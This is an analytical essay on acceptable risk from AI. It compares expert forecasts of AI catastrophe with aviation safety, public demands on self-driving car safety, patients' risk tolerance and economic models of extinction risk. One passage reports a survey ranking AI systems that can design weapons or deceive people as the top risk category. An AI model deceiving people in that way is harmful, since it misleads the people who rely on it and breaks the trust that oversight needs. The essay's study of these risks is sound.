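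Noetel does not show how he calculated that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament yield nearly the same figures. In the tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. A catastrophe meant an event that killed at least 10% of humanity.

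The superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe, including a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, extinction would kill all of them and a smaller catastrophe at least 800 million. The expected number of deaths is therefore at least

0.38% × 8 billion + (2.13% − 0.38%) × 800 million ≈ 44 million

Over 75 years that is about 590,000 deaths a year, and dividing by aviation's 150 gives about 3,900. The AI experts in the tournament gave 12% for a catastrophe and 3% for extinction:

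3% × 8 billion + (12% − 3%) × 800 million = 312 million

This comes to about 4.2 million deaths a year, or 28,000 times the number in aviation. Noetel's comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day is also consistent with 590,000 deaths a year, which is about 1,600 a day, or roughly 320 per plane.

The arithmetic works, but about two thirds of the superforecasters' total comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction, and no one can check a forecast that small against experience. If the superforecasters had said 0.1% and left the chance of a catastrophe unchanged, the ratio would have been about 2,200. The calculation also spreads the deaths evenly over 75 years, whereas Noetel describes the result as the risk that Australians "currently face". The forecasts covered the whole period to 2100, so the forecasters might have expected most of the risk to come soon or decades from now.

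The choice of unit makes an even larger difference. Noetel's ratio compares yearly deaths worldwide. If airlines doubled their flights without changing the risk per flight, aviation deaths would double and the ratio would halve to 2,000, even though AI was no safer. A passenger is more likely to think about her own chance of dying. On the superforecasters' figures, the average person's risk from AI is about 1 in 13,500 a year. The table compares this with the yearly risk to someone who takes ten flights a year, using three of the estimates for flying.

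| Risk per flight | Risk from ten flights | AI compared with flying, superforecasters | AI compared with flying, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 13.7 million (worldwide) | 1 in 1.4 million | 100 times | 710 times |
| 1 in 30 million (Noetel) | 1 in 3 million | 220 times | 1,560 times |
| 1 in 80 million (countries with the best records) | 1 in 8 million | 590 times | 4,160 times |

Measuring risk per hour nearly removes the gap. A yearly risk of 1 in 13,500 is about 1 in 118 million per hour. If a two-hour flight has a 1 in 30 million chance of death, the risk is 1 in 60 million per hour, so an hour of flying would be about twice as dangerous as an hour of living alongside AI. This comparison is a poor guide to policy, because people spend only a few hours a year on planes and would face the risk from AI all the time. But it uses the same forecasts and aviation data as the claim of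 4,000.

Noetel could reply that governments should care about total deaths, and that 4,000 is therefore the right comparison for them. That is a fair defence, but the number is less useful for describing a gap between what the public wants and what it has, because the 94% may have been thinking about the safety of a flight rather than annual crash deaths.

Noetel's broader point, that AI falls well short of aviation's safety standard, is harder to dismiss. By his figure for aviation, the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk would have to be about 220 times too high for AI to be as safe as flying is for someone who takes ten flights a year. If they overestimated the danger tenfold, AI would still fall well short. That conclusion doesn't hold if the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity is close to zero, and aviation data can't settle whether it is.

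### Newer estimates

The tournament's forecasts are now four years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Noetel also worked on this study, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded it. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how much harm 24 types of AI risk would cause by late 2030. They answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers (the Delphi method).

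The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people. Even with practical safety measures in place, the experts gave five of the risks a chance of more than 10%, and all 24 more than 5%.

These percentages are for a less severe outcome than the 2.13% by the end of the century, though they look far more alarming. An event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in losses, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. A million deaths is 1/800 of the tournament's threshold. The financial threshold is lower still in practice, because treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. An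 expert who expected a series of expensive cyberattacks that killed nobody could have given a high probability of catastrophe.

For this reason the results can't update Noetel's ratio. If every catastrophe in the 21.5% killed exactly a million people, there would be 43,000 expected deaths a year, about 290 times the number in aviation. If all of them were purely financial, there would be no deaths, and if some killed hundreds of millions, the ratio could exceed 4,000. Adding up the 24 probabilities would not help, because many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

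Another Australian study rated AI threats partly by deaths per year, which is closer to the unit needed for a comparison with flying. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how 64 experts rated five AI threats to the country using a method that the British government uses for national risks. Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* appears to report the same work. The experts rated the consequences of malicious people gaining dangerous capabilities through AI as "severe", which meant 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic harm. 42% of the experts chose the next category up, "catastrophic", which meant more than 1,000 deaths a year or more than $20 billion in harm.

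In a country of about 28 million people, 200 to 1,000 deaths a year is an annual risk per person of 1 in 140,000 to 1 in 28,000. By Noetel's figure for flying, that is roughly 20 to 110 times the risk from ten flights. But the experts were rating how bad the harm would be if it happened, so the comparison holds only if the harm is certain to happen. The rating could also refer to money instead of lives.

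### What AI could take from aviation

The institutions that lowered aviation's death rate may be a more useful model for AI than the rate itself. Barnett credits collision-avoidance technology, extensive training, and agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board. Noetel wants similar arrangements for AI: mandatory testing of the most advanced systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. He says nine in ten Australians would trust AI more if these were in place.

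There is some evidence that independent audits make airlines safer. Airlines on IATA's register of audited carriers had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. The audits probably don't explain the whole difference, because airlines that pass them may also have newer planes and fly from better airports. Accident investigation is less thorough than aviation's reputation suggests. IATA found that only 63% of accidents between 2019 and 2023 had led to a completed report of the kind international rules require, and only 19% of those in Africa had.

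AI also lacks a fixed limit on risk. Besides the aviation rule, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies more often use "marginal risk", the danger that a new model adds to some baseline, such as the models already available. They do not share a baseline, and they often compare their systems with those of competitors. If each new model adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and every company considers that small enough, ten releases raise the chance by a full point even though each model passed its own company's test.

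Setting a limit is much easier than finding out whether an AI system meets it. Commercial aviation had 38.7 million flights and eight fatal accidents in 2025, so a real decline in safety would show up within a few years. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes three billion trouble-free hours. By the same reasoning, it would take about 3,000 years without an AI catastrophe to show that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI's capabilities and potential for catastrophic harm are growing faster than anyone's ability to assess the risks reliably, and that current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions.

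Regulators also certify planes against failures too rare to observe, so AI's lack of a record is not a complete objection to the comparison. They can do this because engineers know how often the parts fail and how one failure leads to another. Engineers have no comparable list of parts for a large AI model. Its behaviour comes from training, and it may act differently in situations that nobody tested. The calculations can go wrong even in aviation. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019. Regulators then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to make such a correction.

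The analogy is therefore strongest for AI systems whose failures are frequent and limited in scale. *Bounding the Black Box* points out that there is still no accident record or public agreement on acceptable failure rates for AI in emergency response or urgent medical triage. But hospitals could build such a record, and regulators could use it to set a limit and check whether systems meet it. Self-driving cars have already driven and crashed enough for researchers to compare them with human drivers.

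## How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Self-driving cars are the best-studied case of the public putting a number on how safe it wants an AI system to be. Researchers did much of this work when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. Robotaxis, driverless cars that passengers hail with an app, now operate in more than a dozen American cities. Researchers can therefore compare the safety people asked for with the safety they got, and see whether the experience has changed their minds.

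### Four to five times as safe

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) estimated from a survey of 499 people in China that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be acceptable. The estimate came from comparing two groups rather than asking people for a number. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) later repeated the method in South Korea.

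Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. They gave each person, at random, a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents read some statistics on road deaths and then judged eight death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year down to 1 in 10 million. For each rate they chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and the researchers counted "easy" and "fully" as acceptance. A simple curve fitted the answers well:

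share who accept = a − b × log₁₀(death rate)

Here b is the share of respondents who stop accepting the risk with each tenfold increase in deaths. Half of the Chinese respondents accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human driving, but only 0.5 per million from self-driving cars. Across acceptance levels from 30% to 80% of respondents, the accepted death rate for human driving averaged 4.7 times the rate for self-driving cars. In South Korea the ratio was 5.5. For crashes that caused only nonfatal injuries, the ratio was lower, at 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

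Because the curve is logarithmic, small differences in acceptance produce large differences in the ratio:

ratio = 10^(gap in acceptance ÷ b)

Suppose b is 20 percentage points. A gap of 13 points between the two groups gives a ratio of about 4.5, but a gap of 6 points gives 2 and a gap of 20 points gives 10. With about 250 people in each group, sampling error alone could move the gap by up to 9 points. The Korean result makes it less likely that the Chinese one was a fluke, but neither sample was representative. Liu called the original finding "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*

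The death rates that respondents said they would accept are harder to take literally than the ratio. China's actual rate was about 188 per million, some 90 times what half of the respondents would accept from human drivers, yet they presumably kept using the roads. Liu, Wang and Vincent think people put up with this risk because they need to travel. Whatever makes people reject ordinary traffic in a survey probably affects their answers about self-driving cars too, so much of it should cancel out of the ratio. But the ratio can't be used to work out an acceptable number of deaths. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, applied it to the worldwide rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people and got three to five per 100,000, while half of the Chinese respondents would accept only 0.05.

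Liu, Wang and Vincent also checked the ratio directly. They told 120 young Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. These participants found its risk as acceptable as an earlier group had found the risk of an ordinary taxi (4.6 out of 10 in both cases). But participants had rated a self-driving taxi of average safety at 4.0, only about half a point lower. A taxi twice as safe might have closed that gap too, so the result doesn't show that a car has to be five times as safe.

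### Why "safer than average" fails to persuade

Companies and regulators usually compare driverless cars with the average human driver. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) found that most American drivers in an online sample wanted driverless cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. Most also believed that they drove more safely than average, so their standard was higher than the usual one.

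In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. The researchers also asked half of the sample how much safer than average a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same question about a human taxi driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

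A driver who gives the median answer expects to have 34 accidents over a distance in which average drivers have 100. A car that is 10% safer than average would have 90, so by her own estimate, switching to it would make her more than two and a half times as likely to crash. A car would have to be about three times as safe as the average driver just to match her. People who rated themselves as safer drivers did want safer cars. Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that those who thought they were 10% to 50% safer than average wanted a car that was 50% safer, while those who thought they were 70% to 95% safer wanted one that avoided around 90% of accidents.

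Some of this confidence may be justified, because a few dangerous drivers can raise the average accident rate a great deal. If 90 drivers have one accident each and ten have 11 each, the average is two. In that case 90% of drivers are twice as safe as average, and a car only 10% safer than average would be more dangerous for them than their own driving. But only half of drivers can rank in the top half, however accidents are distributed. When Shariff and colleagues asked a second sample of 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers, the median answer was the 76th percentile, so many of them must have been wrong.

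The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter comparisons. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also measures its system against an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for decades, prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the conditions. A passenger who never drinks and drives has good reason to prefer either standard to the average.

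It is less clear that people demand very safe cars *because* they think highly of their own driving. Shariff and colleagues tested this by telling half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Those who were told rated themselves at the 61st percentile on average, while the rest rated themselves at the 73rd. Those who were told also accepted less safe human taxi drivers, but they demanded just as much from self-driving cars. The survey of 896 people found a similar pattern. Respondents who ranked themselves above the 75th percentile had about 80% lower odds than others of accepting a human taxi driver at the 75th percentile, but only about 46% lower odds of accepting a self-driving car.

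That survey had a flaw, however. It gave examples of cars that were 10% or 50% "safer than the average human", then asked people to answer with a percentile. Someone who wanted half as many accidents could have entered 50, even though that meant a car only as safe as the median driver.

### Why people ask more of a machine

In the experiment on self-ratings, participants on average wanted a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human taxi driver to be safer than only 68%. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a label for people's reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs at least as well as a person.

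Liu, Wang and Vincent asked some students in China and South Korea to imagine a taxi driver with an average safety record, and others to imagine a self-driving car with the same record. Those who imagined the self-driving car felt more fear and less trust. Losing control of the car can't be the whole explanation, because passengers don't control a taxi either. Lower trust statistically accounted for the students' lower acceptance of the risk, and fear did not, although fear mattered more for the Korean students' willingness to get in. The researchers measured trust but didn't vary it, so they can't show that it was the cause. Some students may not have believed that the car was as safe as the researchers said.

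Americans became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains between 2019 and 2025, but less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars, according to *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026). People may object less to automation in vehicles they never expected to drive themselves. They may also think, reasonably, that trains are easier to automate because they run on rails.

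The evidence on whether people blame machines more than humans is mixed. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants considered crashes in which a human and a computer shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian, and they blamed the human more when both had made mistakes. Shariff and colleagues suggest that people react to betrayal, meaning harm from something that was supposed to protect them. They cite a study in which participants chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Companies have promoted self-driving cars as a way to save lives, so a death caused by one may provoke the same reaction.

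Some objections to driverless cars have nothing to do with crashes. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,631 Americans' answers in which about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs and more than 62% did not want to ride in one. Respondents with more education or income were more willing to ride, even though they were also more likely to expect job losses and greater inequality.

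### How safe the cars turned out to be

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The last column below divides the human rate by Waymo's.

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Times as safe |
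|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 3.77 | 0.67 | 5.6 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 10.0 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 8.0 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 2.9 |

Overall, Waymo is safer than the Chinese and Korean respondents required, at least for injuries. Most of the variation between cities comes from the human drivers, whose crash rate in San Francisco is more than three times that in Phoenix. A rule that cars must be a fixed number of times safer than local drivers would therefore be easiest to meet where human drivers crash most often.

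Some campaigners want a higher standard. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* reports that in June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously hurt in crashes, proposed that driverless cars be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial deployment. Waymo reaches that level for injury crashes only in San Francisco. It has 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, which makes it about 19 times as safe as human drivers on that measure. But this estimate is based on roughly three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, so the true figure could be as low as about seven times.

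Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to answer the question about deaths that Liu, Yang and Xu asked. American traffic kills about one person per 86 million miles, so at that rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. Waymo acknowledges that it can't yet compare deaths.

The company also compiled these figures itself, though it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data. It raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, and the right adjustment may differ between cities. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Comparing new cars with old ones may explain part of the advantage, but probably not much. In an insurance study, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

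None of this shows that other companies' cars are as safe. SAVE-US, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, counted at least 14 crashes in 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*. The count may include minor collisions, so it can't be compared with the table. But the public may judge all driverless cars by whichever company is in the news.

### Whether acceptance followed

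For years, the American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked people whether they are afraid to ride in a self-driving car. These figures come from Shariff and colleagues, Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
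| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear rose after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. It rose again between 2022 and 2023, when investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system were in the news. It then fell by seven points as robotaxis spread, but in 2025 it was still higher than in 2022, when there were far fewer driverless cars on the road. The share of people who would trust a self-driving car fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2024, then rose to 13% in 2025, according to AAA figures given by Kelley Blue Book. Public confidence should have grown much more if people were responding to safety figures.

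Waymo's ridership still grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. A small minority of enthusiasts in a few cities can produce that growth while most of the country remains unwilling to ride.

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with them than people who haven't. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% of Americans overall would be uncomfortable in one, while 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of people who had never tried it. Riders chose to get in, so they were probably less worried to begin with. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of riders surveyed by the research company Cox Automotive said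 the experience had improved their view. This is better evidence that riding changes people's opinions, though it relies on them remembering what they used to think.

Cox's sample may also be unusually keen on the technology. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% of Cox's respondents had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's figure. Among those who had not, 64% wanted the cars to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. That answer has no number attached, so it can't show whether people now require more or less safety than they did in 2019.

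Passengers can't learn much about a self-driving car's safety from a ride. According to Waymo, human drivers have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, and its own cars have one every 1.5 million. Someone who took a five-mile trip every day would need about 145 years to travel 265,000 miles. If a ride changes people's minds, it is probably because the car drives smoothly and nothing frightening happens.

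Comparisons between cities also suggest, though weakly, that familiarity makes people more comfortable with self-driving cars. The SAVE-US poll found that 36% of people in Austin considered the cars safe, against 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Waymo now operates in all three cities, but only Austin has enough miles to be included in the company's crash comparisons. People in Austin were also the most likely to say that Tesla's robotaxis should not operate (73%, against 60% in Dallas and 65% in Houston), so experience may also lead people to distinguish more between companies. In San Francisco, where the cars have been common for years, 42% of voters called them a good thing and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. These polls don't show what residents thought before the cars arrived, and people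 in Austin and San Francisco may always have been keener on new technology.

Familiarity explains less of the difference between countries. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a YouGov poll in which 31% of Americans said they would be comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 43% of people in Singapore and 39% in Poland. Britain came last at 20%, and more people there worried about jobs than about safety.

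### What carries over to AI in general

These studies suggest that when AI takes over a job from people, such as reading medical scans, the public will want it to be clearly better than the people it replaces. "Five times as safe as a human driver" sets a limit on crashes because human drivers have a crash rate to compare with, but there is no comparable human rate for the disasters that advanced AI might cause.

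Acceptance of robotaxis can also spread from customer to customer, because people who distrust them can keep driving while their neighbours try them first. Pedestrians and other drivers don't get that choice, but each crash harms only a few people, and a city can withdraw the cars. By contrast, people can't try a system that might cause a catastrophe without exposing everyone else to the risk.

Familiarity may have the same effect with AI, and it could mislead people more than it does with cars. If self-driving cars crash too often, the statistics will eventually show it, even if passengers feel safe. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without trouble may also grow more comfortable with AI, but she can learn almost nothing from that experience about the chance of a catastrophe, and she has no crash record to check her impression against.

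## Accepting a chance of catastrophe for large benefits

A survey can state the odds of a catastrophe and ask whether a technology's benefits would be worth the risk. Medical researchers ask patients this kind of question because some drugs that relieve a disease can also kill. They look for a patient's maximum acceptable risk, the highest chance of harm the patient would accept for the benefit.

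Suppose she can stay as she is or take a treatment that kills her with probability p and otherwise works. At her maximum acceptable risk, the two options are equally good:

value of life now = (1 − p) × value of life if the treatment works + p × value of being dead

If death counts as zero, this becomes

p = 1 − (value of life now ÷ value of life if the treatment works)

A patient who thinks her life now is 95% as good as it would be in full health has a maximum acceptable risk of 5%, meaning she would accept up to a 5% risk of death for a cure. This maximum doesn't depend on how risky she thinks a particular drug is. If she thinks the drug's risk is 1%, she takes it. Willingness to pay is a separate measure of how much money she would give up for a benefit. She might, for example, also be willing to sell her house to get the same cure without the risk.

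### What patients will risk

*Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences* (2007) reports a choice experiment with people who had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Patients chose between imaginary treatments that differed in daily symptoms, complications, time between flare-ups and steroid use, and in their risks of lymphoma, serious infections and a brain disease called progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). The maximum acceptable risk for an improvement is its appeal divided by the appeal lost per percentage point of risk.

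In *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences*, one of the average risks that patients would accept was a 0.55% chance of a side effect each year, or about 1 in 180. Someone who ran that risk for ten years would have a 5.4% chance of suffering the side effect.

A newer survey, *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, covered patients with a related disease in several countries. The table gives the average risk they would accept for three improvements in treatment.

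| Improvement | Blood clots | Serious infections | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of remission rises from 20% to 40% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Chance of remission rises from 20% to 60% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| A pill replaces an intravenous drip | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Patients would take about twice the risk for twice the improvement, though this may be an assumption in the researchers' statistical model. They would accept a 1 in 500 risk of cancer just to take a pill instead of having a drip. By Noetel's figure for flying, 60,000 flights carry a 1 in 500 chance of death, although many people survive cancer.

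*Weighing treatment benefits against treatment risks* surveyed 357 Crohn's patients and found that they accepted more risk if they worried little about side effects or if the disease had harmed their quality of life more.

These averages can hide people who make almost no trade-off between benefit and risk. *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease* found that most patients wanted the treatment most likely to keep them in remission, while a smaller group wanted the lowest risk of infection and cancer even if the treatment worked less well. Doctors also differed in *Risk-Benefit of IBD Drugs*, where about half would accept a cancer risk of less than 1% over five years, but 23% wouldn't accept any.

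The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used such evidence in its decisions. Its staff surveyed 540 obese Americans about how they would trade off weight loss, safety and other features of a treatment. According to BioCentury's *FDA integrating patient preference into device decisions*, the agency used the answers to build a tool that estimates the smallest weight loss a patient would accept. In January 2015 it approved the Maestro, an obesity implant that had missed the targets in its main trial, relying partly on the survey, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device*. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, by RTI International, whose researchers worked on the study, calls this the first FDA approval to consider evidence on patients' preferences. The practice spread slowly, and *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into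 the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five completed device decisions that had included such evidence.

### A gamble that includes everyone

SARA also asked respondents about a much larger tradeoff. Noetel reports that half of them wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. As with the delay question, he doesn't give the wording or a death toll, and he doesn't say whether respondents saw any other probabilities. Taken at face value, the answers put the median maximum acceptable risk at about 1%.

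That is a very cautious limit for someone who thinks only of herself. If she expects to live another 40 years and values every year equally, 20 extra years are worth a risk of up to 1 − 40/60, or 33%, even if the catastrophe would certainly kill her. To bring her limit down to 1%, she would have to value each year about 11% less than the year before.

But respondents were also choosing for other people. The FDA could approve an obesity implant for people willing to accept its risks because everyone else could go without. If half the public accepts a 1% risk from AI and half refuses it, no policy can satisfy both. The closest medical case is parents choosing for a sick child, and researchers have surveyed parents separately because they may tolerate a different level of risk than adult patients do.

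A shared risk can also destroy things that survive when people die separately. If eight billion people each ran an independent 1% risk of death, about 80 million would die. If they all shared a single 1% risk, there would be a 99% chance that nobody died and a 1% chance that everybody did. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but in the first, the survivors can raise children and keep institutions going. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that this is why people may accept more risk for themselves than for humanity as a whole. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They also expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think those people seem unusually willing to gamble.

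Medical mistakes are also easier to correct than extinction, which would be permanent. In 2005 the makers of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, withdrew it after some patients developed the brain infection PML, and regulators allowed it back on the market the following year with closer monitoring.

### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

People might refuse small risks of human extinction because they think it is far worse than the deaths of nearly everyone alive. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people hold this view, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and one that kills everyone as worst. The researchers asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes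 or between the second and third. Parfit had thought it was greater between the second and third, because humanity could recover from any disaster short of extinction.

Other groups answered altered versions of the question. The table shows the share in each group who agreed with Parfit.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
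| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a long and extremely happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and neglect the future that extinction would prevent. But many people could give that future a lot of weight and still disagree with Parfit, so the low figures for the standard version don't mean that most people care only about the number of deaths. The catastrophe that kills 80% causes four times as many deaths as the further step to extinction. To call that further step worse, a participant has to think that losing humanity's future is at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths, or 60% of the population.

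The results also complicate SARA's offer. Under the formula for maximum acceptable risk, a better future always justifies a larger risk, but participants who read about a happy future were much more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad. Respondents who hear that AI could bring longer lives and a stable climate may think about how much a catastrophe would take away, and become less willing to risk it.

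*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which participants said how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Participants' median estimates of the actual chance were 5% in the United States and 15% in China.

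These thresholds don't necessarily contradict SARA, because people who give 30% aren't saying they would accept a 29% chance of extinction. Preventing extinction competes with other uses of public money, so a person can put hospitals first and still object to a company adding a 1% risk of extinction. Answers also depend on how researchers ask about priorities. When they asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

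Coleman and colleagues also tested whether people's thresholds affect their priorities. They asked some of their 1,000 American participants to consider a risk to a city of one million people before considering extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants didn't give extinction any more priority over other issues. Training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either. People may therefore choose their priorities first and produce a percentage only when asked for one, which could also be true of SARA's 1%.

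### What economists say a society should accept

Economists have tried to calculate how much risk of extinction a society should accept. In the main model from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI either kills everyone at once, with probability δ, or raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. A government that wants the greatest total welfare should use AI if

welfare without AI < (1 − δ) × welfare with AI

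The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

which is the patient's formula applied to all of humanity.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly people get less out of each extra dollar. Economists call this the curvature of utility. Jones uses a standard formula for the welfare a person gets in a year from consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

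A larger γ means more curvature, and when γ is exactly 1 the formula becomes ū + log c. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets today's consumption at 1 and chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, based on American estimates of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

When γ is 2, the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Life today scores 6, doubling a person's consumption raises that to 6.5, and no amount of wealth can bring it to more than 7. Jones adds up welfare over all future years, and his assumptions about impatience, births and deaths together discount it by 2% a year. The totals are

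without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or about 4.9%. The table shows how this limit changes with curvature and with what AI delivers.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
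| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The limit on acceptable risk falls sharply as the curvature of utility rises, because people already have most of the welfare that consumption can give them. Poorer people have more to gain, so the model implies they should accept more risk. Australians' answers therefore may not apply to poorer countries.

Longer life doesn't lose value in the same way, so halving the death rate raises the limit on acceptable risk to more than 25% even at high curvature. SARA offered a smaller gain of this kind. If AI raised life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 years to 120 and left growth unchanged, the limit would be about 8.5% whether γ was 2 or 3. The people who refused a 1% risk were much more cautious than this limit implies.

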